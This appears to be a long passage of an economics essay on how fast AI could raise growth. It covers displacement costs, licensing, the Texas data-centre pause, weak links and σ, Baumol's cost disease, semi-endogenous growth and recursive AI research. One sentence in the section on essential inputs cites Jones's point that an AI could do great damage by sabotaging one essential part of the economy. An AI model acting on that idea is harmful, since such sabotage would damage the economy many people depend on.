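These figures probably overstate the loss of output. Seniority or a union contract had raised some of the workers' pay above what they could have earned elsewhere, and losing that premium doesn't make them less productive. But part of the lost earnings reflects skills that were useful only in the old job, and losing the use of those skills lowers the level of output until the workers retrain or retire.

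The delay from moving workers between jobs depends on how many have to move at once. American employers lay off a little over 1 percent of their workers in a typical month, or roughly 13 percent a year. If AI displaced 10 percent of workers over ten years, layoffs would rise by about a thirteenth. If it displaced the same 10 percent in one year, layoffs would rise by about three quarters, and far more people would be looking for work at the same time. Davis and von Wachter's results suggest that each displaced worker would then lose more earnings.

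Large changes in what people do for a living have usually been slow. Farming's share of American employment fell from about 40 percent in 1900 to about 2 percent in 2000, an average of 0.4 percentage points a year. Much of the decline happened because farmers' children took other jobs, which is less painful than retraining farmers but takes a generation.

Slow movement between jobs delays the gain from a technology, and the loss of workers' skills reduces it. Neither lowers long-run growth unless new technologies keep displacing people faster than they can change jobs, so that the share without useful work rises every year.

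### Licences, liability and new medicines

About a fifth of American workers hold an occupational licence. If the law requires a licensed person to approve all work, that person's time limits how much AI can increase output. Suppose a legal case takes ten hours, of which two are for checking and signing. Even if AI did the other eight in seconds, a lawyer could handle at most five times as many cases as before. That would still be a large gain, so a licensing rule that only requires approval is much less of an obstacle than one that requires a person to do the work.

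Radiology is a popular test case because the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists. According to Prospect magazine, the Mayo Clinic, a leading American hospital, now uses more than 250 AI models, mostly in radiology, and employs 55 percent more radiologists than in 2016. In a talk titled *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan says that nobody seems to have identified an ability in which radiologists still beat AI, and suggests that a job may be more than a bundle of tasks. Licensing may partly explain why radiologists have kept their jobs, but hospitals also order more scans when reading them becomes cheaper, so we can't tell from this case how much the law matters.

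Liability is different because often nobody knows what the rule is. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a think tank, argues that organisations hesitate to build AI into their core processes when responsibility is unclear. A hospital might prefer a doctor who makes twice as many mistakes as an AI system if the doctor's insurer pays for the doctor's mistakes but the hospital would have to pay for the AI's. Courts and insurers can settle such questions, so unclear liability mainly delays adoption. But courts need actual cases, which arise only after someone has used the system and something has gone wrong.

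Most of the wait for a new medicine comes from testing it on people, which often takes many years. Approval is quicker, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the American regulator, aims to review a standard application in about ten months. Suppose finding a drug takes four years, trials take seven and approval takes one. If AI found drugs instantly, each would reach patients after eight years instead of twelve, and abolishing the review would save only one more year. But the number of new drugs each year would not rise permanently unless AI also found more good candidates and hospitals could test them all.

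### The Texas pause on data centres

New restrictions can appear much faster than old ones disappear. On August 3, 2026, Governor Greg Abbott of Texas ordered state agencies to stop connecting new data centres to the power grid until they had audited them, as Texas Public Radio reported in *Gov. Greg Abbott pauses new data centers until energy, water usage audit* (2026). ERCOT, the company that runs most of the state's grid, complied the same day. Large power users had asked for 474 gigawatts, more than five times the highest demand the grid had ever met, and data centres accounted for about 90 percent of the requests.

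Much of that demand was speculative. According to the National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads*, ERCOT's September review placed only 204 projects, needing 66.4 gigawatts, in its top category, and excluded 373 projects, needing 302.2 gigawatts, from its first group study. Separating out the serious projects could even speed them up. The pause also led more firms to give the state information. Jacobs, in *Texas hits pause on 1,800 data center projects*, reports that only 28 of 377 firms had answered an earlier survey. By early November, with connections at stake, ERCOT had responses from 93 percent of 465 projects.

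In September, Abbott also halted environmental permits for data centres. Permitting resumed on November 16, but by November 28 there was no public sign that the pause on grid connections had ended. By then, Abbott had lost his bid for re-election to Gina Hinojosa. La Nación's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers* reports that she had promised to keep approvals on hold until the legislature passed new laws.

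The pause resembles resistance by people who stand to lose, but here the opponents are residents worried about electricity bills and water rather than competitors worried about profits. Its effect on national growth is probably small. By the estimates given earlier, data-centre investment at the pace expected for 2026 adds between 0.1 and 0.4 percentage points a year to American growth. If a quarter of that investment were in Texas and all of the Texas share came a year late, growth that year would be at most 0.1 points lower, and most of the loss would be made up later. The pause also may not apply to projects that generate all their own power, or to about 50 counties outside ERCOT's area, according to the National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections And Calls For Verification* (2026).

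### Whether competition weakens the brakes

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the broadest case that institutions will keep AI's effects gradual. They distinguish between inventing AI methods, turning them into products, and getting people and organisations to use them. A breakthrough in methods can be sudden, but the later stages require testing, new habits and sometimes new laws. They therefore expect AI's large economic effects to take decades.

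Narayanan and Kapoor's main evidence comes from high-stakes decisions. They examined about 50 uses of software that predicts people's behaviour, such as whether a defendant will reoffend, and found that most still relied on decades-old statistical methods. They also describe a tool the company Epic made to detect sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which meant the doctor suspected an infection. Failures of this kind give regulators good reason to insist on slow testing. Narayanan and Kapoor cite the FDA's supervision of medical devices and the European Union's AI Act as examples of regulation that enforces it.

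Simple methods may also have survived because complicated ones didn't predict much better, which would make the 50 uses weaker evidence that safety concerns limit adoption. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that the lag between innovation and use needs more empirical study. In the blog post *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens accepts that high-stakes uses spread slowly but thinks Narayanan and Kapoor still understate AI's impact.

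Competition is the main reason to expect these brakes to weaken. A VoxEU column on the guild research describes how American iron-ore mines stagnated in the 1970s and early 1980s. When Brazilian mines began to compete with them, unions agreed to change working practices and productivity rose sharply. In *The wealth of nations depends on how open they are*, Parente tells Postrel that trade is "great for getting rid of these vested interests". A country that blocked AI in an exporting industry would probably lose customers to one that allowed it.

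Institutional barriers to AI are likely to weaken sooner in software, manufacturing and other traded industries than in health care, law and construction, because customers can buy ore from abroad much more easily than surgery or a court hearing. New firms built around AI must still follow licensing laws, even if they avoid old routines. Competition between governments doesn't always prevent restrictions either. Texas had presented itself as friendly to data centres, yet it imposed its pause while New York had its own moratorium.

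In *The Great Inflection*, Besiroglu gives a different reason to expect faster change. Earlier machines each automated a small part of production and required many other things to change at the same time. An AI system that could do everything a person does could take over a whole job with fewer changes around it. This would reduce the cost of reorganising, but it would leave open who is liable for the system's mistakes, and it would give the people who held those jobs more reason to organise against it.

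AI companies can also use AI in their own research without waiting for anyone else's approval. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* contrasts Narayanan and Kapoor's view with *AI 2027*, a scenario in which a company develops superintelligence largely inside its own laboratory. Rules on medicine and law would hardly slow that work, though they would still delay much of the superintelligence's effect on the rest of the economy.

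The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023) goes further and argues that present institutions could not survive growth of 30 percent a year. Building that fast would mean overriding property rights on a huge scale, so predicting explosive growth also means predicting a change of political regime. That seems right for a country that has to fit new power lines and factories around existing towns. The argument is much weaker against growth of 4 or 5 percent, which some rich democracies sustained for years after the Second World War.

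### What emergencies show

Governments can change rules within weeks when the need seems urgent. As Covid spread in March 2020, Medicare, the American public insurer for older people, began paying for remote appointments much more widely, and many states let doctors licensed elsewhere treat their residents. Remote Medicare visits rose from about 840,000 in 2019 to 52.7 million in 2020, according to the US health department. Regulators also authorised the first vaccines within a year of scientists publishing the virus's genome.

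Remote appointments spread that quickly because doctors and patients already had phones and computers, and the old rules were the main obstacle. Vaccines needed much more than a change of rules. Governments paid for factories before they knew whether the vaccines worked, and infection was so common that trials produced results quickly. The emergency also gave almost everyone a shared goal. AI that replaces accountants, by contrast, would benefit many people slightly and harm a few a great deal, which is when lobbying tends to work best. A war or an intense race between states might create similar urgency, as past wartime mobilisations did.

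The evidence on what job loss costs workers is solid, and the evidence that lobbies delay technologies is reasonably good, but the claim that institutions will slow AI in particular still rests mostly on analogy. Researchers could use the Texas pause to get better evidence by comparing projects that need ERCOT's approval with similar ones in the counties outside its area. Comparing states that change their licensing rules for AI at different times would be even more useful, since it would test directly whether the law or something else is holding adoption back.

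The adoption formula gives a rough idea of how much slow institutions might matter. Suppose AI would raise output by 20 percent everywhere, and that adoption takes 10 years to go from 10 to 90 percent in two thirds of the economy, but 30 years in a heavily regulated third. Extra growth would then peak at about 1.5 percentage points, instead of 2 if the whole economy adopted AI in 10 years. This assumes that growth in the rest of the economy doesn't depend on what the regulated third produces. If it does, the loss could be much larger.

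## Why rapid progress in a few tasks moves the total so little

When one industry becomes more productive, the gain to the whole economy depends on how large the industry is. Charles Hulten proved in 1978 that, for small changes,

growth of total TFP = growth of the industry's TFP × the industry's sales as a share of GDP

If an industry's sales equal 4 percent of GDP and its productivity rises by 1 percent, the country's TFP rises by 0.04 percent. The industry needs 1 percent fewer inputs for the same output, and the inputs it no longer needs can produce something else. Gains in several industries add up. The industries' sales shares total more than 100 percent of GDP because firms also sell to one another. The theorem behind this calculation assumes an efficient economy, in which prices reflect costs and inputs already go where they are most valuable.

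The theorem becomes unreliable when changes are large. In *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks*, Baqaee and Farhi (2019) compare Walmart with American electricity production, each with sales of about 4 percent of GDP. By Hulten's theorem, losing a given fraction of either would do equal damage. But Walmart's customers can go to other shops, while most firms can't operate without power. As electricity became scarce, its price and share of spending would rise sharply, and each further loss would reduce output by more than the last.

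To correct for this, Baqaee and Farhi multiply the change by the average of the industry's share before and after it. Between 1973 and 1980, world oil production fell about 13 percent below its trend. At oil's 1972 share of 1.8 percent of world GDP, the shortfall would have reduced world output by 0.23 percent. But the share had reached 7.6 percent by 1979, and using the average of the two shares raises the estimate to 0.61 percent. The share then fell to around 1 percent by 1999, according to NBER's *How Microeconomic Disruptions Affect the Macroeconomy*. An industry's share of spending is therefore a poor measure of how essential it is.

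If an essential product becomes abundant, its price and share of spending fall, and further progress adds less and less to total output. Jones points out that the same logic makes sabotage more dangerous. AI could do great damage by disabling one essential part of the economy, even if excelling at a few tasks adds little to output.

### How averaging steadies growth

Total productivity growth can be steady even when growth in each industry is erratic. Suppose an economy has 100 equally large industries, and productivity growth in each varies from year to year with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. If the variations are independent, the industries' good and bad years largely cancel out, and the standard deviation of total growth is only 1 point. Independence is a fairly good approximation for the United States, where Baqaee and Farhi find an average correlation between industries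 of less than 5 percent.

Fluctuations in different industries cancel out less when one industry is very large. If one accounts for a fifth of the economy and 80 others for 1 percent each, the standard deviation of total growth rises to 2.2 percentage points. Xavier Gabaix made this argument about giant firms in 2011, and Daron Acemoglu and colleagues made a similar one in 2012 about suppliers that many other industries depend on.

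To add 2 percentage points to national growth, an industry with sales of 2 percent of GDP would have to more than double its productivity every year. Not even the computer industry has come close to that. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, put total factor productivity growth in the American computer and electronics industry at 12.8 percent a year from 1987 to 2017. At that rate, an industry with sales of 2 percent of GDP adds about a quarter of a point to national growth. Activities making up a third of GDP would need productivity growth of only 6 percent a year to add 2 points.

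Averaging across industries smooths AI's effect on total growth only if AI improves some kinds of work much sooner than others. If AI raised productivity growth by 2 percentage points in every industry in the same year, total growth would also rise by 2 percentage points.

### Baumol's cost disease

The economist William Baumol explained in the 1960s why an industry with fast productivity growth tends to become a smaller share of the economy. Suppose people spend half their money on manufactured goods and half on care, such as nursing and teaching. Productivity grows by 5 percent a year in manufacturing and 1 percent in care. Workers can move freely between the two and earn the same wage in both, so goods become steadily cheaper relative to care.

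How spending shifts depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily more of one thing makes up for less of another. If σ is 0.5 and goods become 10 percent cheaper relative to care, people buy about 5 percent more goods relative to care, so spending on goods falls by about 5 percent relative to spending on care.

| Year | Price of goods relative to care | Goods' share of spending | Goods' contribution to growth | Total growth |
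|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 50% | 2.5 points | 3.0% |
| 25 | 0.38 | 38% | 1.9 points | 2.5% |
| 50 | 0.14 | 27% | 1.4 points | 2.1% |
| 100 | 0.02 | 13% | 0.6 points | 1.5% |

Manufacturing progresses as fast in year 100 as in year 0, but it contributes only a quarter as much to growth. People are far richer by then and consume more manufactured goods and more care. The "disease" is that care keeps getting more expensive relative to manufactured goods, and overall growth drifts towards care's slower rate of 1 percent.

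Faster progress in manufacturing speeds up this process. If productivity there grew by 10 percent a year, total growth would start at 5.5 percent, then fall to 3.3 percent after 25 years and 2.0 percent after 50. By then the economy would be growing slightly more slowly than in the table, although people would be richer. If σ were above one, cheaper goods would instead take a growing share of spending, and total growth would rise towards the manufacturing rate.

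Baqaee and Farhi estimated how much such shifts have slowed American productivity. They added up each industry's TFP growth from 1948 to 2014 twice, once with the industries' actual shares in each year and once with their 1948 shares throughout. With the 1948 shares, TFP would have risen by about 87 percent, but it actually rose by 68 percent. The gap of 19 percentage points is roughly 0.2 or 0.3 points of growth a year.

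Baumol's mechanism accounts for only part of that gap. The estimate also includes the effect of people spending more of their income on health care and education as they get richer, whatever happens to prices. But other research supports the general finding. The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* cites work by Acemoglu, Autor and Patterson, who found that uneven innovation across American industries has slowed total productivity growth.

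### What unlimited output of some tasks would be worth

The same reasoning applies to the separate tasks that go into making a product. Economists usually describe it with a production function in which σ is the same at every level of output. Suppose tasks with a share *s* of total costs increase their output to *a* times its present level, while the others change theirs to *b* times its present level. Total output then becomes *y* times its present level, where

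y^(−r) = s × a^(−r) + (1 − s) × b^(−r), with r = (1 − σ)/σ

If σ is below one, *r* is positive, so a^(−r) shrinks towards zero as *a* grows. Let AI make the first group of tasks infinitely productive and leave the others unchanged, so that *b* is 1. The first term disappears, leaving y^(−r) = 1 − s, and therefore

y = (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

Jones and Tonetti derive this result and call the remaining tasks "weak links", because their output limits the total no matter how well the other tasks are done. Software accounts for about 2 percent of American GDP. With σ at 0.5, infinitely productive software would raise GDP by about 2 percent. With σ at 0.3, the value Jones and Tonetti prefer, it would raise GDP by less than 1 percent.

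Cognitive work has a larger cost share. Labour receives about two thirds of GDP, and Jones and Tonetti assume that half of this pays for tasks someone could do remotely on a computer, which makes the share one third. At a σ of 0.3, unlimited cognitive work raises GDP by 19 percent (their paper gives 18). The table compares this with the effects of smaller increases in cognitive work.

| σ | Cognitive work doubles | Cognitive work rises tenfold | Cognitive work is unlimited |
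|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 14% | 19% | 19% |
| 0.5 | 20% | 43% | 50% |
| 0.75 | 24% | 80% | 238% |
| 1 | 26% | 115% | no limit |

σ makes only a moderate difference to the gain from doubling cognitive work, and Hulten's theorem, which gives the last row, is fairly accurate for an increase of that size. The gain from an unlimited increase depends heavily on σ. When σ is low, most of the gain comes from the first increases. If σ is 0.3, going from ten times as much cognitive work to an infinite amount adds almost nothing. The Gradient gives a similar example, in which AI makes writing 100 times faster but leaves construction unchanged, and the economy only doubles. The formula gives almost exactly that result if the two activities have equal shares and σ is 0.5.

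### Where the displaced workers go

The 19 percent figure assumes that the output of all other tasks stays the same. But unlimited artificial cognitive work would free half the workforce, measured by wages, for other work. If they all moved into the remaining human tasks and were as productive there as the people already doing them, the output of those tasks would double. With machines and buildings unchanged and σ at 0.3, GDP would then rise by 48 percent instead of 19.

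Spread evenly over 20 years, a 48 percent gain would add about 2 points a year to growth, enough to double the American trend for those two decades. A 19 percent gain would add 0.9 points. Whether automating cognitive work could cause a sudden break in growth therefore depends heavily on what displaced workers do next. The 48 percent figure is certainly optimistic, because it requires accountants to become as good at nursing or plumbing as nurses and plumbers, and the evidence on job loss suggests that many would not. The 19 percent figure is pessimistic, because it counts displaced workers' labour as worth nothing.

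Both figures also leave out any further spread of automation into the remaining tasks.

### The evidence on σ

Most estimates of σ come from studies of how easily firms substitute capital for labour. Jones and Tonetti cite a review by Gechert and colleagues that puts the average at 0.3, while Oberfield and Raval estimate 0.5 to 0.7 and Young about 0.4 to 0.5. Jones and Tonetti argue that these numbers are upper limits for σ between tasks. When machines become cheaper, firms also use them for tasks that people used to do, so capital and labour look easier to substitute for each other than tasks are.

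They also look at computers. Chips have become vastly more powerful since the 1970s, yet the share of American business income that goes to the owners of computers and other information technology has fallen from about 3.7 percent to 3.0 percent, after rising to 4.3 percent in the late 1990s. If computing were a good substitute for other inputs, its share should have risen as it became abundant. This is good evidence that σ has been below one for computing. It is less useful for choosing between 0.3 and 0.75, because people were also finding new uses for computers, which pushed the share up. The data also largely predate the data-centre boom, which may have reversed part of the decline.

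Studies of supply chains find even lower values over short periods. Baqaee and Farhi use an elasticity of almost zero between materials and parts, since a car maker short of tyres can't fit extra windscreens instead. They set consumers' elasticity between the products of different industries at 0.9, following several studies that put it slightly below one. Products from different firms in the same industry are usually good substitutes, with an elasticity above one.

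None of these studies measures how easily cognitive work can replace physical work, which the calculation requires. Replacement probably also gets easier with time. A hospital with unlimited diagnostic advice but too few nurses can do little about the shortage this year, but over 20 years it might redesign treatment so that patients need less nursing. Applying the consumers' value of 0.9 to all cognitive work gives an economy 38 times larger, which is hard to believe, but it shows how sensitive the formula is to σ when σ is close to one.

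Estimates of σ may also be unreliable for predicting the effects of very large changes. Researchers estimate σ from the moderate changes that have occurred, and for moderate changes different values of σ give similar results. In the table, doubling cognitive work raises GDP by 14 percent at the lowest value of σ and 24 percent at 0.75. Errors in the data could easily hide that difference, but when cognitive work is unlimited, the gains are 19 percent and 238 percent. The formula also assumes that σ stays constant far outside the range anyone has observed.

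Much of the disagreement about AI and growth concerns these weak links. Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) attributes the gap between the two groups largely to how seriously they take bottlenecks in production. Bayesian Investor's blog post *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) predicts growth of at least 30 percent a year by 2040 and disputes how tightly weak links will constrain it. Nearly every estimate of σ between broad kinds of inputs is below one, which supports the economists on the direction of the effect, but the evidence doesn't support much confidence in any particular limit.

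### Two forecasts from one formula

Many economists' forecasts of AI's effect are low for a simpler reason, which is that they multiply several fractions together. In 2024, Acemoglu and, separately, Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel applied a version of Hulten's theorem to AI. They multiplied the share of GDP from tasks AI could affect by the proportion of those tasks where using it would be profitable, the average cost saving, and labour's share of the value produced. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* lists their inputs side by side.

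| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel |
|---|---|---|
| Share of GDP from tasks AI could affect | 20% | 60% |
| Share of those tasks where AI pays | 23% | 50% |
| Average cost saving | 27% | 40% |
| Labour share | 53.5% | 57% |
| TFP gain over ten years | 0.66% | 6.8% |
| TFP gain per year | 0.07 points | 0.68 points |

Aghion and Bunel's number is higher in every row, and the ratios multiply to produce the tenfold difference. Almost half of the disagreement comes from the estimates of how many tasks AI could affect, and another third from the estimates of how many of those would be worth automating.

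Acemoglu's first two inputs together imply that AI will affect 4.6 percent of the economy's work within ten years. That looks too low, since people were already using generative AI in 5.7 percent of working hours by mid-2025, although using AI during an hour doesn't mean the work is automated. His cost saving of 27 percent is easier to defend because it is close to the gains found in real workplaces. Combining it with Aghion and Bunel's first two inputs gives a little over 0.4 percentage points a year. An OECD forecast from the same year, listed by Cunningham (2025), ranges from 0.25 to 0.6 points.

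In *AI and Growth*, Aghion and Bunel (2024) also estimate the effect without the formula. They compare AI with past technological revolutions and get 0.8 to 1.3 percentage points a year. The MIT page also lists more recent scenarios from Korinek and colleagues, which run to 2030 and work out to 0.12, 0.51 and 2.10 points a year. Only the last scenario would come close to doubling American growth. It assumes that AI could affect half of all tasks, that people use it in 60 percent of cases, and that it more than doubles productivity where they do.

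Weak links hardly matter in the two 2024 calculations. A cost saving of 27 or 40 percent on a limited part of the economy's work is too small to shift spending shares much, so simple multiplication is accurate enough. If AI turned out to be far more capable, both forecasts would be too low and weak links would start to matter.

The formula holds AI's abilities and the list of tasks it can affect fixed for the decade. It also leaves out new products and any output firms lose while they reorganise. The most important omission is research. Aghion and Bunel, in *What AI means for growth and jobs*, distinguish between automating the production of goods and services and automating the production of new ideas, and the formula covers only the first. An AI system that helped chemists find a better battery would raise productivity in transport and electricity supply, including at firms that never used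 AI.

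## Why more research raises growth slowly

Long-run growth depends largely on how fast research produces new ideas, such as a better battery. In the best-known growth models of the early 1990s, doubling the number of researchers permanently doubled the growth rate. In *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth* (1995), Charles Jones compared this prediction with the US record. The number of American scientists and engineers working in research and development had risen from under 200,000 in 1950 to almost a million in 1987. According to the models, growth should have risen about fivefold, but it had not risen.

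### The knowledge equation

Jones proposed a different equation for how much knowledge increases each year:

dA/dt = R^λ × A^φ

*A* is the stock of knowledge, which economists usually measure by TFP, and dA/dt is how much it rises in a year. *R* is research effort, such as the number of researchers. The exponent λ describes how much extra researchers add. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles progress, and λ is lower if some duplicate each other's work. The exponent φ describes how existing knowledge affects new research. It is positive if earlier discoveries help, as the microscope helped biologists, and negative if people find the easy ideas first and leave the hard ones.

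Dividing both sides by *A* gives the growth rate:

growth of A = R^λ / A^(1 − φ)

The older models assumed that φ equals 1, so that the growth rate depends only on *R*. If φ is below 1, the denominator rises as knowledge accumulates, and a constant number of researchers produces ever slower growth. Growth stays constant only if the top and bottom of the fraction grow at the same rate. The top grows at λ times the growth rate of research, and the bottom at (1 − φ) times the growth rate of knowledge. In the long run, therefore,

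growth of A = λ × growth of R / (1 − φ)

Economists call this theory semi-endogenous growth. If λ is 1 and φ is −2, knowledge grows a third as fast as research effort, so research effort has to grow by 3 percent a year to keep knowledge growing by 1 percent. On this view, the fivefold rise in researchers was needed to keep growth steady.

The theory also gives a reason to expect slower growth. Research effort has grown faster than the population because a rising share of people do research, and that share can't rise forever. If the number of researchers grew by only 1 percent a year, knowledge would eventually grow by a third of a percent a year.

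### Are ideas getting harder to find?

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) measured research productivity, which they define as the growth rate divided by the effective number of researchers. They calculate that number by dividing research spending by the wages of highly educated workers, so that higher salaries aren't counted as more research.

Across the United States, research effort has risen by a factor of 23 since the 1930s, while research productivity has fallen by a factor of 41. A given amount of research now produces about half as much growth as it did 14 years ago.

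Bloom and colleagues also followed individual products and industries, because national totals could be misleading. The extra researchers might be working on new kinds of products, while research on each product stays as productive as ever. The number of transistors on a computer chip has doubled about every two years since the early 1970s, a pattern known as Moore's Law, but each doubling now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did then. For corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat, the productivity of research into higher yields fell by about 5 percent a year on average, although one measure for cotton rose slightly. Research productivity also fell for new drugs and in most of the companies they examined.

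| Case | Period | Change in research productivity per year | 1 − φ (if λ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| US economy | 1930–2015 | −5.1% | 3.1 |
| Agriculture, worldwide research | 1980–2010 | −5.5% | 3.3 |
| Chip density | 1971–2014 | −6.8% | 0.2 |

The last column shows how much harder research becomes as knowledge grows. In the economy as a whole, each 1 percent rise in knowledge made further growth about 3.1 percent harder. Research productivity fell fastest for chips, but chip density was rising by about 35 percent a year, so each 1 percent improvement made the next only 0.2 percent harder. This difference matters a great deal for AI because AI runs on chips.

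Part of the national decline in research productivity comes from measuring progress in percentages. If Philippon is right that TFP rises by fixed amounts, a constant flow of ideas produces a falling growth rate. But American TFP has risen only about fourfold since the 1930s, so research productivity has still fallen roughly tenfold when progress is measured by the amount TFP rises. Research statistics also leave out many improvements that people make during ordinary work, so the exact size of the decline is uncertain, but it is too large and too widespread for measurement to explain all of it.

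### What doubling research would do

Suppose λ is 1 and φ is −2, close to the estimate for the American economy. Research effort has been growing by 3 percent a year and knowledge by 1 percent. Research then doubles overnight and goes on growing by 3 percent a year from its new level. After *t* years, knowledge will be this many times as high as it would otherwise have been:

(2 − e^(−0.03t))^(1/3)

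| Years after the doubling | Growth of knowledge | Knowledge above its old path |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0% | 0% |
| 10 | 1.6% | 8% |
| 25 | 1.3% | 15% |
| 50 | 1.1% | 21% |
| Eventually | 1.0% | 26% |

Growth doubles immediately, but half of the extra growth is gone after 13.5 years because researchers use up the easier ideas sooner. Knowledge ends up 26 percent higher than it would otherwise have been, and then grows no faster than before.

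In practice, research also increases more gradually, because it takes years to train scientists and build laboratories. If research started growing by 6 percent a year instead of 3, without an initial jump, the growth rate of knowledge would eventually double, but it would take 18 years to get halfway to the new rate. Output would respond even later, because firms have to adopt the new ideas.

In *Aggregate Implications of Innovation Policy* (2019), Andrew Atkeson and Ariel Burstein studied how much governments could achieve by paying for more research. Using a model that covers several standard theories of innovation, they find that subsidies of a reasonable size can raise productivity and output only a little within 20 years, although the eventual benefit to people may be substantial. The result depends largely on how much extra research raises growth at first and how much existing knowledge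 helps later research (φ in the knowledge equation).

The 20-year result is more reliable than the long-run one because φ matters less over a short period. The table shows the effect of the same doubling of research for three values of φ, assuming that knowledge was growing by 1 percent a year beforehand.

| φ | Gain in knowledge after 20 years | Eventual gain |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 13% | 26% |
| 0.5 | 20% | 300% |
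| 1 | 22% | no limit |

A more realistic subsidy might raise research by 10 percent. Knowledge would then be only 1.5 to 2 percent higher after 20 years, whichever value of φ is correct. So ordinary research policy can't make growth jump, even if ideas are not getting harder to find.

### When machines do the research

So far, research effort has depended on how many people do research, but AI could make it depend on the results of earlier research. Better software would let the same chips run more AI researchers, or more capable ones, which could then improve the software again. Higher economic output could also pay for more chips.

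Take the software loop first, and suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Research effort *R* then rises in proportion to the quality of the software *A*, so *A* can replace *R* in the knowledge equation:

growth of A = A^(λ + φ − 1)

If λ + φ is greater than 1, every improvement makes the next one come faster. When φ is below 1, the same condition is

λ / (1 − φ) > 1

Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* explains that the usual model lets researchers use history to judge the feedback loop between AI and software research. They can do this by using the ratio of knowledge growth to research growth in the long-run formula. If software has improved faster than the research effort behind it grew, AI that took over the research could sustain an acceleration.

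Small differences in the ratio have large effects. Suppose software efficiency is tripling every year when AI takes over, and λ is 1. If the ratio is 1.2, the yearly improvement rises from threefold to ninefold in 2.7 years, and the equation gives infinite quality after 5.5 years. Infinite quality is impossible, so the equation must stop being accurate before then. If the ratio is 0.8, the yearly improvement falls to 1.7-fold in less than four years.

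Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones derived conditions of this kind for the whole economy in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017). In one case, machines do all the research but people still help produce goods. A fixed share of output pays for the machines. As in the Solow model, a 1 percent rise in knowledge eventually raises output by 1.5 percent when the capital share is one third. Research effort rises by the same 1.5 percent, so growth accelerates only if

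1.5 × λ / (1 − φ) > 1

With λ at 1 and φ at −2, the left side is only 0.5. Each 1 percent rise in knowledge leads to another 0.5 percent, which leads to another 0.25 percent, and so on, for a total of 2 percent. With this feedback, doubling research would eventually raise knowledge by 59 percent instead of 26 percent, but growth would not keep accelerating.

In *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (2023), Trammell and Korinek review many models of both goods production and research. In a later revision, they conclude that automating research would speed up an economic transformation but might not produce one by itself.

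AI could still cause a sudden jump in growth without a self-sustaining loop. If it raised effective research effort tenfold overnight, knowledge growth in the earlier example would jump from 1 to 10 percent a year. After ten years, growth would have fallen back to 3 percent, and knowledge would be about 50 percent higher than it would have been otherwise. For this to happen, AI would have to multiply every input to research by ten, including experiments.

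### Linked research sectors

Progress in one field can also compensate for diminishing returns in another. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models an economy in which several research sectors improve one another. For example, better software makes AI researchers more productive in chip design, and better chips make it possible to run more AI researchers in every field.

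Suppose that AI does all the research on both software and chips, and that the number of AI researchers is proportional to software quality multiplied by chip quality. Suppose also that λ/(1 − φ) is 0.6 for software and 0.5 for chips. Neither software nor chip improvements could sustain an acceleration alone, because each ratio is below 1, but together they can, because the ratios add up to 1.1.

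The historical figures for chips are much more favourable than that. Bloom and colleagues estimate 1 − φ at 0.2, which gives a ratio of 5. If the ratio for software is 1, the total is 6, and automating only a sixth of the tasks in both kinds of research would be enough.

The full model in *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, includes the rest of the economy and lets higher output pay for more research and chips. They use data on past research to estimate how quickly returns diminish. In the model, automating 13 percent of tasks in every sector would start explosive growth, and automating 8 percent would double long-run growth. A task in chip research counts about ten times as much towards the threshold for explosive growth as a task in producing goods and services. In one simulation, AI does all software research and 5 percent of the work elsewhere,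 and the model's output becomes infinite within six years.

These thresholds are low partly because the calculation assumes an elasticity of substitution of one between tasks, which rules out weak links. With a lower elasticity, the feedback weakens as AI workers multiply. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge this and show that AI can offset the weakening if it keeps taking over new tasks fast enough. They also note that an economy just above the threshold might take many decades to reach explosive growth.

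The thresholds also rely heavily on the past record of chip research, which may not continue as transistors approach physical limits. Better designs must be manufactured in factories that take years to build. The 13 percent figure is therefore stronger evidence that links between sectors matter than it is of how much automation an explosion would require.

Forethought, a research organisation where Davidson works, is fairly confident that AI progress would accelerate. Its paper *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* estimates the chance that a loop could sustain an acceleration by itself at about 50 percent for software, 65 percent for chip technology and 80 percent for chip production. These estimates are based on judgement rather than calculation. For software, Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* makes the historical comparison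 described above and finds that software has probably improved faster than research effort has grown.

### Experiments and computing power

AI companies have to test ideas for better training methods, which takes computing power. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite an estimate that 90 percent of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments and other work that did not directly produce a released model.

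Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate that researchers' salaries make up about a third of the cost of training AI models. Suppose computing power accounts for the rest, and σ between researchers and computing power is 0.5. Under the formula for weak links, unlimited AI researchers with no additional computing power for experiments would then raise research effort by only 50 percent. If σ were 1 or more, there would be no limit to the increase. Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate σ from past changes in wages and computing costs, but their results were inconclusive, so nobody knows which case is closer to the truth.

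Computing power also limits how useful discoveries are. Some methods save a lot of computation in very large training runs but little in small ones. If companies stopped building larger data centres, AI researchers might keep finding such methods but not have enough chips to benefit from them.

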